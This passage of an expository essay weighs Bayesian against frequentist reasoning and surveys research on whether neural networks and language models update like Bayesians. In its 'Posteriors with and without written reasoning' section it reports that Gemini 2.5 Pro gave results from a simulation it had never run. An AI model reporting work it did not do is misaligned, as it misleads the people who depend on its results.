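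No algorithm can do much better than this in every case. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips and a billion forecasters guess at random. Any algorithm will make 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest of the billion forecasters will make only about 4,700.

Steinhardt contrasts this with the usual Bayesian guarantee that no method does better if the data came from the prior. He thinks this condition rarely holds, and that Bayesian methods that work well anyway must rely on some other, unstated assumption.

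Whether exponential weights is Bayesian depends on the loss. It is Bayesian if η = 1, each tipster announces a probability for every outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. (This loss has no upper limit, so the bound of 322 does not apply.) Step 4 then multiplies each weight by that probability, which is the likelihood, and dividing by the total weight gives exactly the Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior. If the tipsters are Ada's two hypotheses about her coin, their shares after three heads are 0.80 and 0.20, as before.

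With squared error the answer changes. The biased-coin hypothesis forecasts heads at 0.8 and loses 0.04 each time heads comes up, while the fair-coin hypothesis loses 0.25. After three heads with η = 1, their shares are 0.65 and 0.35. Here e^(−loss) is not a likelihood, because the likelihoods of heads and tails must add up to 1, and these values add up to 1.49 under the biased-coin hypothesis and 1.56 under the fair-coin one. The learning rate is also odd from a Bayesian point of view, because the same results change Dora's trust less if she expects a longer season. For a billion tipsters, the rate should be 0.13 if she plans 10,000 races and 0.013 if she plans a million.

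Steinhardt extends the method to every program a computer could run, penalizing complicated ones, and calls the result a frequentist version of Solomonoff induction. A Bayesian can fairly call the penalty a prior, but the method's guarantee also holds for losses other than logarithmic loss and doesn't require anyone to believe the prior.

### When the truth lies outside the models

Under logarithmic loss, Bayesian updating also has a regret guarantee, which holds whatever the data if the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, showed how this guarantee can fail for larger collections of hypotheses.

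His theorems concern an endless sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, with forecasts scored by expected logarithmic loss. Bayesians do very well if the process that generates the data belongs to their model class. For any class, however large, and any rival forecasting method, there is a prior on members of the class with which a Bayesian loses at most about 8 log₂ n bits more than the rival over n symbols, whichever process in the class is the true one. For a million symbols, this bound is about 160 bits, plus a smaller term.

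A Bayesian predictor can do worse than another method when the data may come from any source and the models serve only as experts to compete with. Ryabko constructed a class of models for which some predictor has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret per symbol shrinks to zero on any data and against every model in the class. But every Bayesian predictor whose prior is confined to that class has, on some data, regret that grows in proportion to the number of symbols. Any such class has to be uncountable (too large for its members to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

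His construction uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. It has one expert for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s settles quickly enough at, say, 11%. As long as the data match its sequence, each expert forecasts a 1 with probability 0.11 and a 0 with probability 0.89. After the first mismatch, it forecasts only 2s.

If the data follow one of these sequences, the expert for that sequence loses about 0.5 bits per symbol, but a Bayesian cannot tell in advance which expert that is. Each symbol is the first mismatch for some of the experts, which then switch to forecasting 2s. They gave that symbol the same probability as the experts that still match, so the Bayesian has no reason yet to trust them less and must reserve probability for a 2 that never comes. For any prior on this class, there are sequences on which the Bayesian therefore loses at least another 0.5 bits per symbol.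 The total is at least 1 bit per symbol, no better than always giving 0 and 1 equal probabilities. A forecaster who ignores the experts, treats the data as flips of a coin with an 11% bias and reserves a little probability for runs of 2s loses only about 0.5 bits per symbol.

The winning forecast is itself a weighted average of a few hypotheses, so a Bayesian who had thought of them could have made it, and the result does not favor frequentists. Ryabko argues that every other way of combining these experts fails too, including methods like Dora's, and he writes that his conclusions do not concern Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference. He recommends enlarging the model class until it contains the true process, even if parts of that process then remain unpredictable. The theorem counts against averaging over whatever models are available, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner,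 who has every hypothesis.

Agents that choose actions face a further problem, because they may believe that their actions affect what happens next. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose observations are independent of its actions but happen to spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long period of reward if the agent keeps taking an action that reduces its reward now. The agent complies and gets nothing, and then a new message contains an apology and a bigger promise. For some priors, an agent that follows the optimal policy for that prior can keep complying for a substantial part of its life, because its other hypotheses all make Morse code very improbable.

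Low regret in the environments an agent was prepared for doesn't guarantee that it will do well in others either. An agent prepared only for slot machines, whose payouts depend only on the current choice, could have a policy of choosing badly for as long as its observations strictly alternate. Slot machines hardly ever produce long alternating runs, so the agent's expected regret on them is tiny, but in a world that does alternate it would choose badly forever. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory designed for agents whose hypotheses omit the truth, but the same essay describes its guarantees so far as pretty weak.

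### Gelman and Shalizi on model checking

Social scientists nearly always work with models they know are not exactly true. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician, and Cosma Shalizi argue that Bayesian methods are valuable but that the usual philosophy behind them is mostly wrong. In that philosophy, a scientist learns by watching the posterior probabilities of rival theories rise and fall. Gelman and Shalizi think that scientists learn most by building a model, working out its consequences and finding where it fails.

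Their example is a study of how income affects voting in the American states. They started with a model in which some states lean further Republican than others but income has the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses showed that this model did not fit, so they let the effect of income differ between states. They found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the larger model failed too, and they had to expand it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. Bayesian inference was useful because it let them fit models with many parameters, including parameters for states with few respondents.

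They recommend posterior predictive checks. The statistician draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, repeats this many times, and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulated data. Suppose Ada flips her coin 100 times and the results alternate between heads and tails throughout. With only her two hypotheses, her credence that the coin is fair rises to within one part in a billion of certainty. A check would immediately reveal a problem that her posterior doesn't show, because her outcome changed from one flip to the next all 99 times it could, while simulated flips of a fair coin would change about 50 times.

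Ada could have included alternating coins among her hypotheses, but Gelman and Shalizi argue that however many models they think of, there are always others that hadn't occurred to them. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve this, because even if a statistician could work out its likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior a great deal. Yudkowsky suggests comparing the best hypothesis's actual logarithmic score with its expected score. This would catch many failures but not Ada's. The fair-coin hypothesis gives every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, so its actual score always equals its expected score.

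Gelman and Shalizi also argue that if the ridge regression penalty can be read as a prior, a prior can equally be read as a penalty that makes estimates less sensitive to noise in the data. They doubt that priors in applied work express anyone's beliefs, since most statisticians don't believe their models are true, and they treat a prior as one more assumption to test.

*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this position falsificationist Bayesianism. Mayo, a philosopher, thinks that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed an error if there were one. She is critical of Bayesian philosophy, yet Gelman regards his own approach as essentially the same as hers. So a statistician can use Bayes' theorem routinely without thinking that it explains how science works.

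### Logical omniscience

Standard Bayesian inference cannot represent uncertainty about whether a mathematical claim is true when the claim can be proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Most people who haven't looked it up would give this a credence of about 0.1. But if the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and by the rules of probability a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An ideal Bayesian is therefore as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the credence has to be 0. By the same argument, an ideal Bayesian must be certain of every mathematical theorem, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

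The Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement. If Ben considers 10p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always take the winning side of the bet. Ben would lose without having done anything foolish, since he just hasn't had time to do the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute weakened the argument so that a reasoner has to be safe only from some bookmakers. In their model, each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in the statement. A slow process of deduction outputs theorems one after another, while traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using strategies computable in polynomial time (on day n, the number of steps is at most some fixed power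 of n). A trader exploits the market if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed sum. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the reasoner keeps charging 5 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7" for later and later digits of π. A trader who buys one share each time will collect a dollar about once in ten purchases and make about 5 cents a share on average, so the trader's profit grows without limit. The definition rules this out, so the price must approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can predict the digits. A trader could likewise profit from a price of 15 cents by selling shares.

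*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also states the main theorem, that a computable logical inductor exists for any process of deduction. Garrabrant and colleagues build one using the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it would not trade. They combine the possible traders into a single one, adding more every day, and set each day's prices so that the combined trader would not trade.

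A logical inductor eventually learns any pattern in mathematical truths that an efficient trader could profit from, often long before there is a proof. For example, if a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the inductor learns to predict this without running the program each time. In the limit, its credences obey all the rules of probability. They also give every sequence of bits at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties people have wanted in a good reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow.

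Logical induction lacks the others, or does not clearly have them. A logical inductor's credence in a general claim may not approach 1 even if every instance of the claim is confirmed, and no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can avoid this. The guarantees also hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. Still, it is an account of good reasoning in which credences can break the rules of probability at any given time. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats it as a departure from Bayesianism for that reason, though he doesn't think the label matters much.

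### Is the ideal a guide for real reasoners?

In his earlier essay, *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo rejects the idea that an ideal Bayesian is a useful model for people or AI systems, though he does not object to Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal Bayesian with Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up the right response to every possible input in a gigantic table. Blockhead could act with perfect intelligence for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works, because it doesn't think. Ngo thinks the same of Solomonoff induction, because it gets its answers by simulating every possible universe, which he sees as a different activity from reasoning rather than a perfected form of it.

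Ngo then imagines an agnostic, Alice, who sincerely tries to become more like the ideal. Since an ideal Bayesian has already taken all old evidence into account, she proposes to ignore her old evidence. She also offers to consider every far-fetched hypothesis she can think of, calculate her credences to many decimal places, and be certain of whatever she seems to have observed. Each time, her Bayesian friend Bob tells her not to be silly. He is left advising her to start from base rates, think of degrees of belief as probabilities, and keep updating. Alice points out that frequentists care about base rates too. Ngo concludes that each piece of advice should be judged on its own merits.

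A commenter answered by comparing Bayesian inference to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Its equations do not themselves make a car use less fuel, but they help engineers see where energy is wasted. Another commenter had worked on a spelling and grammar checker at a large company and realised that its tangled code was essentially multiplying a prior by evidence. Two exponents in the formula differed, which Bayes' theorem could not explain. The commenter investigated and found that the team had been testing the program partly on its own training data. Fixing the mistake improved performance. This is a single anecdote, but it is the kind of benefit that Ngo doubts. Even after the fix, the program did not exactly follow Bayes' theorem, which requires both exponents to be 1. They were equal to each other but had a different value.

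In the later essay, Ngo describes Bayesian inference as a special case of good reasoning that applies when people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true. In his view, most of the work of science is constructing those hypotheses. He writes that if every doctorate in fundamental physics had supplied even one bit of usable evidence about how to unify quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have unified them long ago. One critic replied that nothing in Bayesianism prevents people from building better models, but agreed that it offers almost no guidance on how to build them.

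### What would count against a Bayesian explanation

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, another forum essay, contends that people can find a Bayesian explanation for almost any algorithm, however bad. It adds that least squares works well although no genuine prior produces it. An extremely wide prior comes close, but the better-known explanation uses no prior. If the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is linear in the data. A Bayesian commenter replied that a very wide prior is good enough, since anyone who got a coefficient of a trillion would suspect a mistake. The commenter added that a frequentist estimator can be any function, whereas Bayesian inference allows a much smaller set.

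The commenter is right that requiring a Bayesian interpretation excludes some methods. No prior would lead Ada to guess "fair" on heads and "biased" on tails. But the requirement also excludes the statistician who lost one flip out of 100 and still got a good estimate, and it allows the one who always answers 0.9. So whether a method has a Bayesian interpretation doesn't settle whether it works. Requiring a prior that somebody could believe would exclude the statistician who always answers 0.9, but it would also exclude the minimax estimate, which works well for coins that are close to fair.

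Yudkowsky has said that to change his mind about Bayesianism, he would want to see refutations of the Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem, the complete class theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, as well as a rival epistemology that survives the same scrutiny. Steinhardt accepts the theorems but thinks they establish less than people suppose. Yudkowsky's other test is whether a reasoner with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior ever gives a wrong answer. It is almost impossible for Bayesianism to fail this test, because one can always attribute a bad forecast to a poorly calibrated prior.

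A commenter on Steinhardt's essay who works on causal inference suggested a more concrete test. The FCI algorithm infers possible causal structures from the independences among variables. In one case, A is independent of B, C is independent of D, and no other independence holds, with no assumptions about the shapes of the distributions. The commenter knew of no one who could write down a likelihood for this case, and without one there is no standard Bayesian account of why the algorithm works. This is a gap in current knowledge, though, and somebody may fill it.

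Comparing methods would be more informative. If a method works because it is close to Bayesian inference, moving it closer, with the same assumptions about the data, should improve its predictions, and moving it further away should make them worse. If exact inference from priors that people honestly held kept predicting worse than methods that use no prior, that would count against the explanation. A Bayesian could still blame the priors, but would have to name better ones before seeing the results.

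## Do neural networks reason as Bayesians? The evidence

Neural networks are a good place to look for unintended Bayesian inference, because engineers seldom give them an explicit prior. They start with random weights (the network's adjustable settings) and train the network by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a small batch of examples. This process might amount to Bayesian inference over the functions the network could learn. A separate question is whether the trained network, with its weights frozen, updates like a Bayesian on new evidence. Training could follow Bayes' theorem closely and still produce a network that updates badly, if the training examples never required good updating.

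### The prior in a network's random weights

Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues showed that an image classifier can reach zero training error even on randomly labelled pictures, where it can only memorise the labels. Such a network could also memorise correctly labelled pictures and guess at new ones, but in practice it usually classifies new pictures well.

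Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, looked for the explanation in the network's state before training. Suppose we repeatedly draw random weights for a network that labels every input 0 or 1, and record its labels for a fixed list of inputs each time. Each list of labels is one function, and the share of draws that produce it is its prior probability. To get the posterior, a Bayesian discards every function that mislabels a training example and rescales the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same.

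This prior strongly favours simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and allow about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten its list of 128 labels, and found that a function's prior probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity, but in ordinary networks the fall in probability nearly cancels this growth, so the total probability is roughly the same at each level of complexity.

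To find out whether the bias towards simplicity matters, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more probable in one type of network. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Nearly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, networks with the weakened bias made many more errors than networks with the strong one, even though their prior still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Neither kind of network did well on very complex targets. So the bias helps only to the extent that the patterns in the data are simple.

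### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing weights at random, and gradient descent could add a bias of its own. To check this, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network from different random starts. They stopped each copy after its first pass through the training data with no classification errors, and counted how often each function appeared. They also estimated each function's Bayesian posterior probability with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The experiments covered several types of network and tasks that included classifying handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

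The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Gradient descent mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with a high posterior. Even among those, the probability that gradient descent found a function was approximately equal to its posterior probability, and the two correlated "remarkably well". The 2020 paper concludes that networks generalise mainly because of the prior in their architecture, and that gradient descent, to a first approximation, samples from the posterior.

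Some differences remained. Changing the variant of gradient descent or the number of examples per batch changed the probabilities slightly but measurably. The comparison also covered only functions that gradient descent had found, so it could omit a function with a high posterior probability that gradient descent always missed. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who instead approximated networks of finite width by random sampling, found larger differences between Bayesian and ordinary training.

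The 2023 study, by some of the same researchers, supports these earlier results. Multiplying the prior by an approximate likelihood predicted how complex the functions learned by gradient descent would be, for networks with either the strong or the weak bias. The study also narrowed the claim. The prior helps explain why oversized networks generalise at all, but the smaller differences explain why one design or training recipe beats another, which is what engineers mostly want to know. Both papers concern classifiers that make no errors on their training data, so the result may not apply to language models, which never predict their training text perfectly.

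This evidence best fits the second-strongest of the three versions of the Bayesian thesis, approximate inference from a reasonable prior, although the prior here is a property of the network's architecture rather than anyone's beliefs.

### In-context learning as inference

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Once trained, it can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

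Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained this with a simplified picture of the training text. The source of each document first draws a concept, such as "short biographies", from a prior. It then generates the words with a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits visible symbols as it goes. The concept determines how probable each move is. The best possible predictor of such documents has to infer the concept from the words so far:

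P(next word given prompt) = sum over concepts of P(next word given concept and prompt) × P(concept given prompt).

Ada used the same kind of average to forecast her fourth flip. But a prompt full of examples differs from ordinary text. A biography normally goes from a nationality to an occupation, while the prompt goes from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still comes to dominate the average if the evidence in each example outweighs the misleading effect of these joins between examples. Suppose each example is four times as probable under the right concept as under its rival, and the join before it can favour the rival by at most a factor of two. The odds then at least double with each example, so ten examples multiply them by at least 1,024.

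They also trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind. Both transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and an older type of network learned in context. Two results went beyond the theory: larger models learned better from the prompt even when smaller ones predicted the training text equally well, and accuracy depended on the order of the examples. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later Bayesian accounts, including one that treats in-context learning as a form of topic modelling.

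The proof assumes that the model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly. Any model that did so would match the Bayesian average, whatever its internal workings. Real language models are imperfect, so only experiments can show how closely they match the Bayesian average.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test for data whose order carries no information. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the rest. The model's forecast for the first missing patient should equal its average forecast for the tenth, made after it has generated results for the nine before. Those nine results came from the model, so they add no information about the drug. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property.

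A Bayesian with a uniform prior on a coin's bias satisfies it. After three heads, she forecasts heads with probability 4/5. If she imagines that the next flip is heads, her forecast for the one after rises to 5/6, and if she imagines tails, it falls to 4/6. Weighted by how probable she thinks each result is, these average to

4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5.

Any other prior on the bias would also pass, because every future flip depends on the bias in the same way. A predictor that moved to 0.90 after a simulated head and 0.60 after a simulated tail would average 0.84, so its probability of heads would rise on average just from conditioning on its own output. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

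Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. When the prompt contained 50 coin flips and the models generated 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian. GPT-4 was the main exception, falling outside the range for two of the three coins. When the models generated 100 flips, they fell outside it more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed when the prompt described patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The researchers also found that as the prompt grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

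Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long runs are weak evidence for this, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at some point in 100 steps. They recognised this problem and relied mostly on short runs. Even in short runs, a failure rules out only Bayesians who are sure that the order of the flips is irrelevant. Someone who suspected that the coin might be swapped could reasonably forecast later flips differently from the next one.

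### Biased coins and fading memory

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the Bayesian view. They read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from open models, most of them with 2 to 8 billion weights. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Stating the coin's true bias in the prompt had little effect on models without extra training in following instructions, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Showing the models example flips worked better. Three flips greatly improved the forecasts, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's true bias.

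Another experiment examined the updates themselves, using sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' forecasts did not match those of an ordinary Bayesian, who counts every flip equally. They were much closer to those of a forecaster who multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. An ordinary Bayesian has γ = 1. The best-fitting value was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, and between 0.31 and 0.91 for the other models.

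Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian. For several models, though, the discount is large. With γ at 0.88, a flip counts for 28% as much as one made ten flips later. With γ at 0.47, it counts for about 0.05% as much, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the last few flips.

Discounting old flips can be sensible when the coin may change, as it did here, and a Bayesian who allowed for changes would do something similar. But if that explains the discounting, the two versions of Llama would have to correspond to very different expectations about how often coins change. The discounting forecaster also passes the martingale test. With γ = 0.5 and one imaginary head and tail to start from, the forecast after three heads is 0.94. It then moves to 0.97 after a head or 0.47 after a tail, and the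 weighted average is again 0.94. Yet this forecaster's predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips, so a model can pass the test without being the kind of Bayesian it was meant to detect.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

If Bayesian inference makes reasoners capable, more capable models should be closer to it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using statements in ordinary language. In one example, a speaker's favourite author might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Imran and colleagues used separate copies of a model to measure the prior odds of the two authors, the likelihood of the evidence given each author, and the posterior odds.

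By Bayes' theorem, the change in the log odds should equal the log likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases. The slope measures how much the models' log odds changed for each unit of change that their own likelihoods required.

| Family | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
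| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.0 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.3 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.8 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

A correlation does not measure the size of the updates, however, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1. With the largest Qwen model's slope of 0.48, evidence that was 16 times as probable under one hypothesis would shift even odds to about 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Every model updated too little, and Imran and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect it has to do with how improbable the evidence sentences were. They tested no instruction-tuned models and none with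 more than 15 billion weights. Larger models are also not better at every task, since Gupta and colleagues found that in the coin experiments they were, if anything, slightly worse at learning from the flips.

### Answers that settle down

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Since its own answers contain no new evidence, its average probabilities should stay the same, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers before becoming stable.

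Putting a few independently generated answers in the prompt at the start reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Combining the two methods worked best, both for Llama and for a second model, OLMo 3 7B.

A model's answers could be stable and still wrong. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama's settled answers were correct 50% of the time when it started without the extra answers, compared with 78% when it answered once. Starting with five answers brought accuracy back to 78% but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20. Adding fine-tuning reduced that gap to 0.07, below the 0.11 for answering once. Kim and colleagues therefore call the martingale property necessary for valid Bayesian inference but no guarantee of good calibration, since even the forecaster who announces a 70% chance of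 rain every day would satisfy it.

### Posteriors with and without written reasoning

The models in these experiments had to give a probability immediately, but newer models can write out long reasoning first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) examines how much this helps.

The first test was for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in the models' answers to forecasting questions. When each question was asked in a separate chat, most sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. When the questions were asked in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model may thus have credences that are coherent within a conversation but not across conversations.

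The main experiment used invented worlds with eight classes of protein. Each model received a prior, the results of up to six measurements, and the probability distributions linking proteins to measurements. It then had to state its posterior. In a second task, a version of Twenty Questions about animals, the correct posterior was calculated from the model's own likelihoods. When they did not write out their reasoning, all five models moved far from the correct posterior after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, each gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than did a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

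With reasoning switched on, the three models that had the option produced nearly exact posteriors for the proteins, and Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder protein task had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and noticed that it needed a simulation, but then reported results from a simulation it had never run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came very close to the right posterior.

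This is the best evidence so far that language models can do Bayesian inference when the problem is fully specified. For the proteins, though, the prompt supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods, so the models only had to calculate. They did not have to come up with the right hypotheses, which Ngo considers most of the work of science.

### Belief states inside the network

Another line of research examines the network's internal activity instead of its answers. For *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols from Mess3, a hidden Markov process with three hidden states. In one version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own symbol (A, B or C) 85% of the time and each of the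 other two symbols 7.5% of the time.

The best forecast of the next symbol requires a credence for each of the three hidden states. Suppose an observer starts with a credence of 1/3 in each. Seeing A changes the credences to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If B comes next, the observer first allows for a possible change of state and then updates on B, which gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Because the three credences add up to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and each new symbol moves the point. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

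Shai and colleagues recorded the activations in the transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They fitted a linear map from these activations to the triangle, and the result closely resembled the fractal. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that such a pattern is useful for prediction because two pasts that lead to nearby points call for similar predictions about the whole future, not just the next symbol.

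Mess3 is an awkward test case because its next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the three credences, so a network that stored only its forecast of the next symbol would produce the same picture. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this by using several hidden Markov processes. The study prompted Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf language model, with only a sequence of symbols, and then decoded the credences from its activations. For every process except Mess3, the activations gave a better estimate of the credences than the true next-symbol probabilities could. They also contained information about the credences that could not be worked out from the last few symbols.

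Evidence from natural text is thinner. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a hidden Markov chain to steer the style and content of ordinary-looking text written by a language model. Transformers trained on this text learned the chain's belief geometry. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, which was trained on real text, for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It found 13 candidates, but only three passed one test of whether position within the shape carried extra predictive information, and four passed another. The paper calls this preliminary evidence.

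### From behaviour to mechanism

Two programs can give the same forecasts and work differently inside. A program that counts h heads in n flips and forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, but it never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. Training makes this kind of agreement likely. Language models learn by minimising logarithmic loss, and if the training data come from a mixture of sources, the Bayesian average of the sources' forecasts has the lowest expected loss. Any training method that gets close to that minimum will therefore yield nearly Bayesian forecasts, however the model computes them.

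The work on belief states narrows the range of possible mechanisms by showing that some networks encode the relevant credences in a form that is easy to extract. But the researchers fitted the map that extracts them, and a network could encode this information without using it. A stronger test would change the activations to encode a different credence, then check whether the forecasts change by the amount Bayes' theorem requires.

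Part of the mechanism is visible in reasoning models, because they write down the likelihoods and multiply them. But the same models give poor posteriors when they have to answer immediately. They have learned Bayesian inference as a procedure they can carry out, much as a statistician can calculate a posterior on paper and still misjudge the odds in conversation.

These results don't settle whether models succeed because their reasoning is close to Bayesian. In the protein worlds, models with more accurate posteriors did better, but the Bayesian posterior was bound to be the best guide because the experimenters had generated the worlds from the stated probabilities. For the common-sense questions, nobody could specify a correct posterior, and making Llama's answers more coherent sometimes made its confidence less accurate.

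## Honest reasoners with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

Aumann proved in 1976 that honest people with a common prior can disagree only until both their credences are common knowledge. The result surprised economists. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that they could not believe Aumann's paper when they were students, and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow.

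### Information partitions and common knowledge

A machine draws a ball numbered from 1 to 9, with every number equally likely, and pays a prize if the number is 3 or 4. Ada learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Ben learns only whether the number is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or is 9. Each knows the other's groups but not which one the other has learned. The ball drawn is number 1, so Ada knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

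Ada's three groups are her information partition. An information partition sorts all possible states of the world into cells, and two states share a cell if the person could not tell them apart. Ada's partition covers what she would know in every state, not only the actual one, and Ben needs this information to work out what her remarks imply.

Both know that the number is at most 4, but this is not common knowledge. Ben cannot rule out 4, in which case Ada's cell would be 4–6 and she could not rule out 5 or 6. If the number were 5 or 6, Ben's cell would be 5–8, and so on. To find what is common knowledge, we start with Ada's actual cell, add every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, add every cell of Ada's that overlaps the result, and continue until nothing changes. The set grows from 1–3 to 1–4, then to 1–6, 1–8 and finally 1–9. So their only common knowledge is that the ball has one of the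 nine numbers. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a forum essay that explains this construction, remarks that common knowledge is a much stricter requirement than it sounds.

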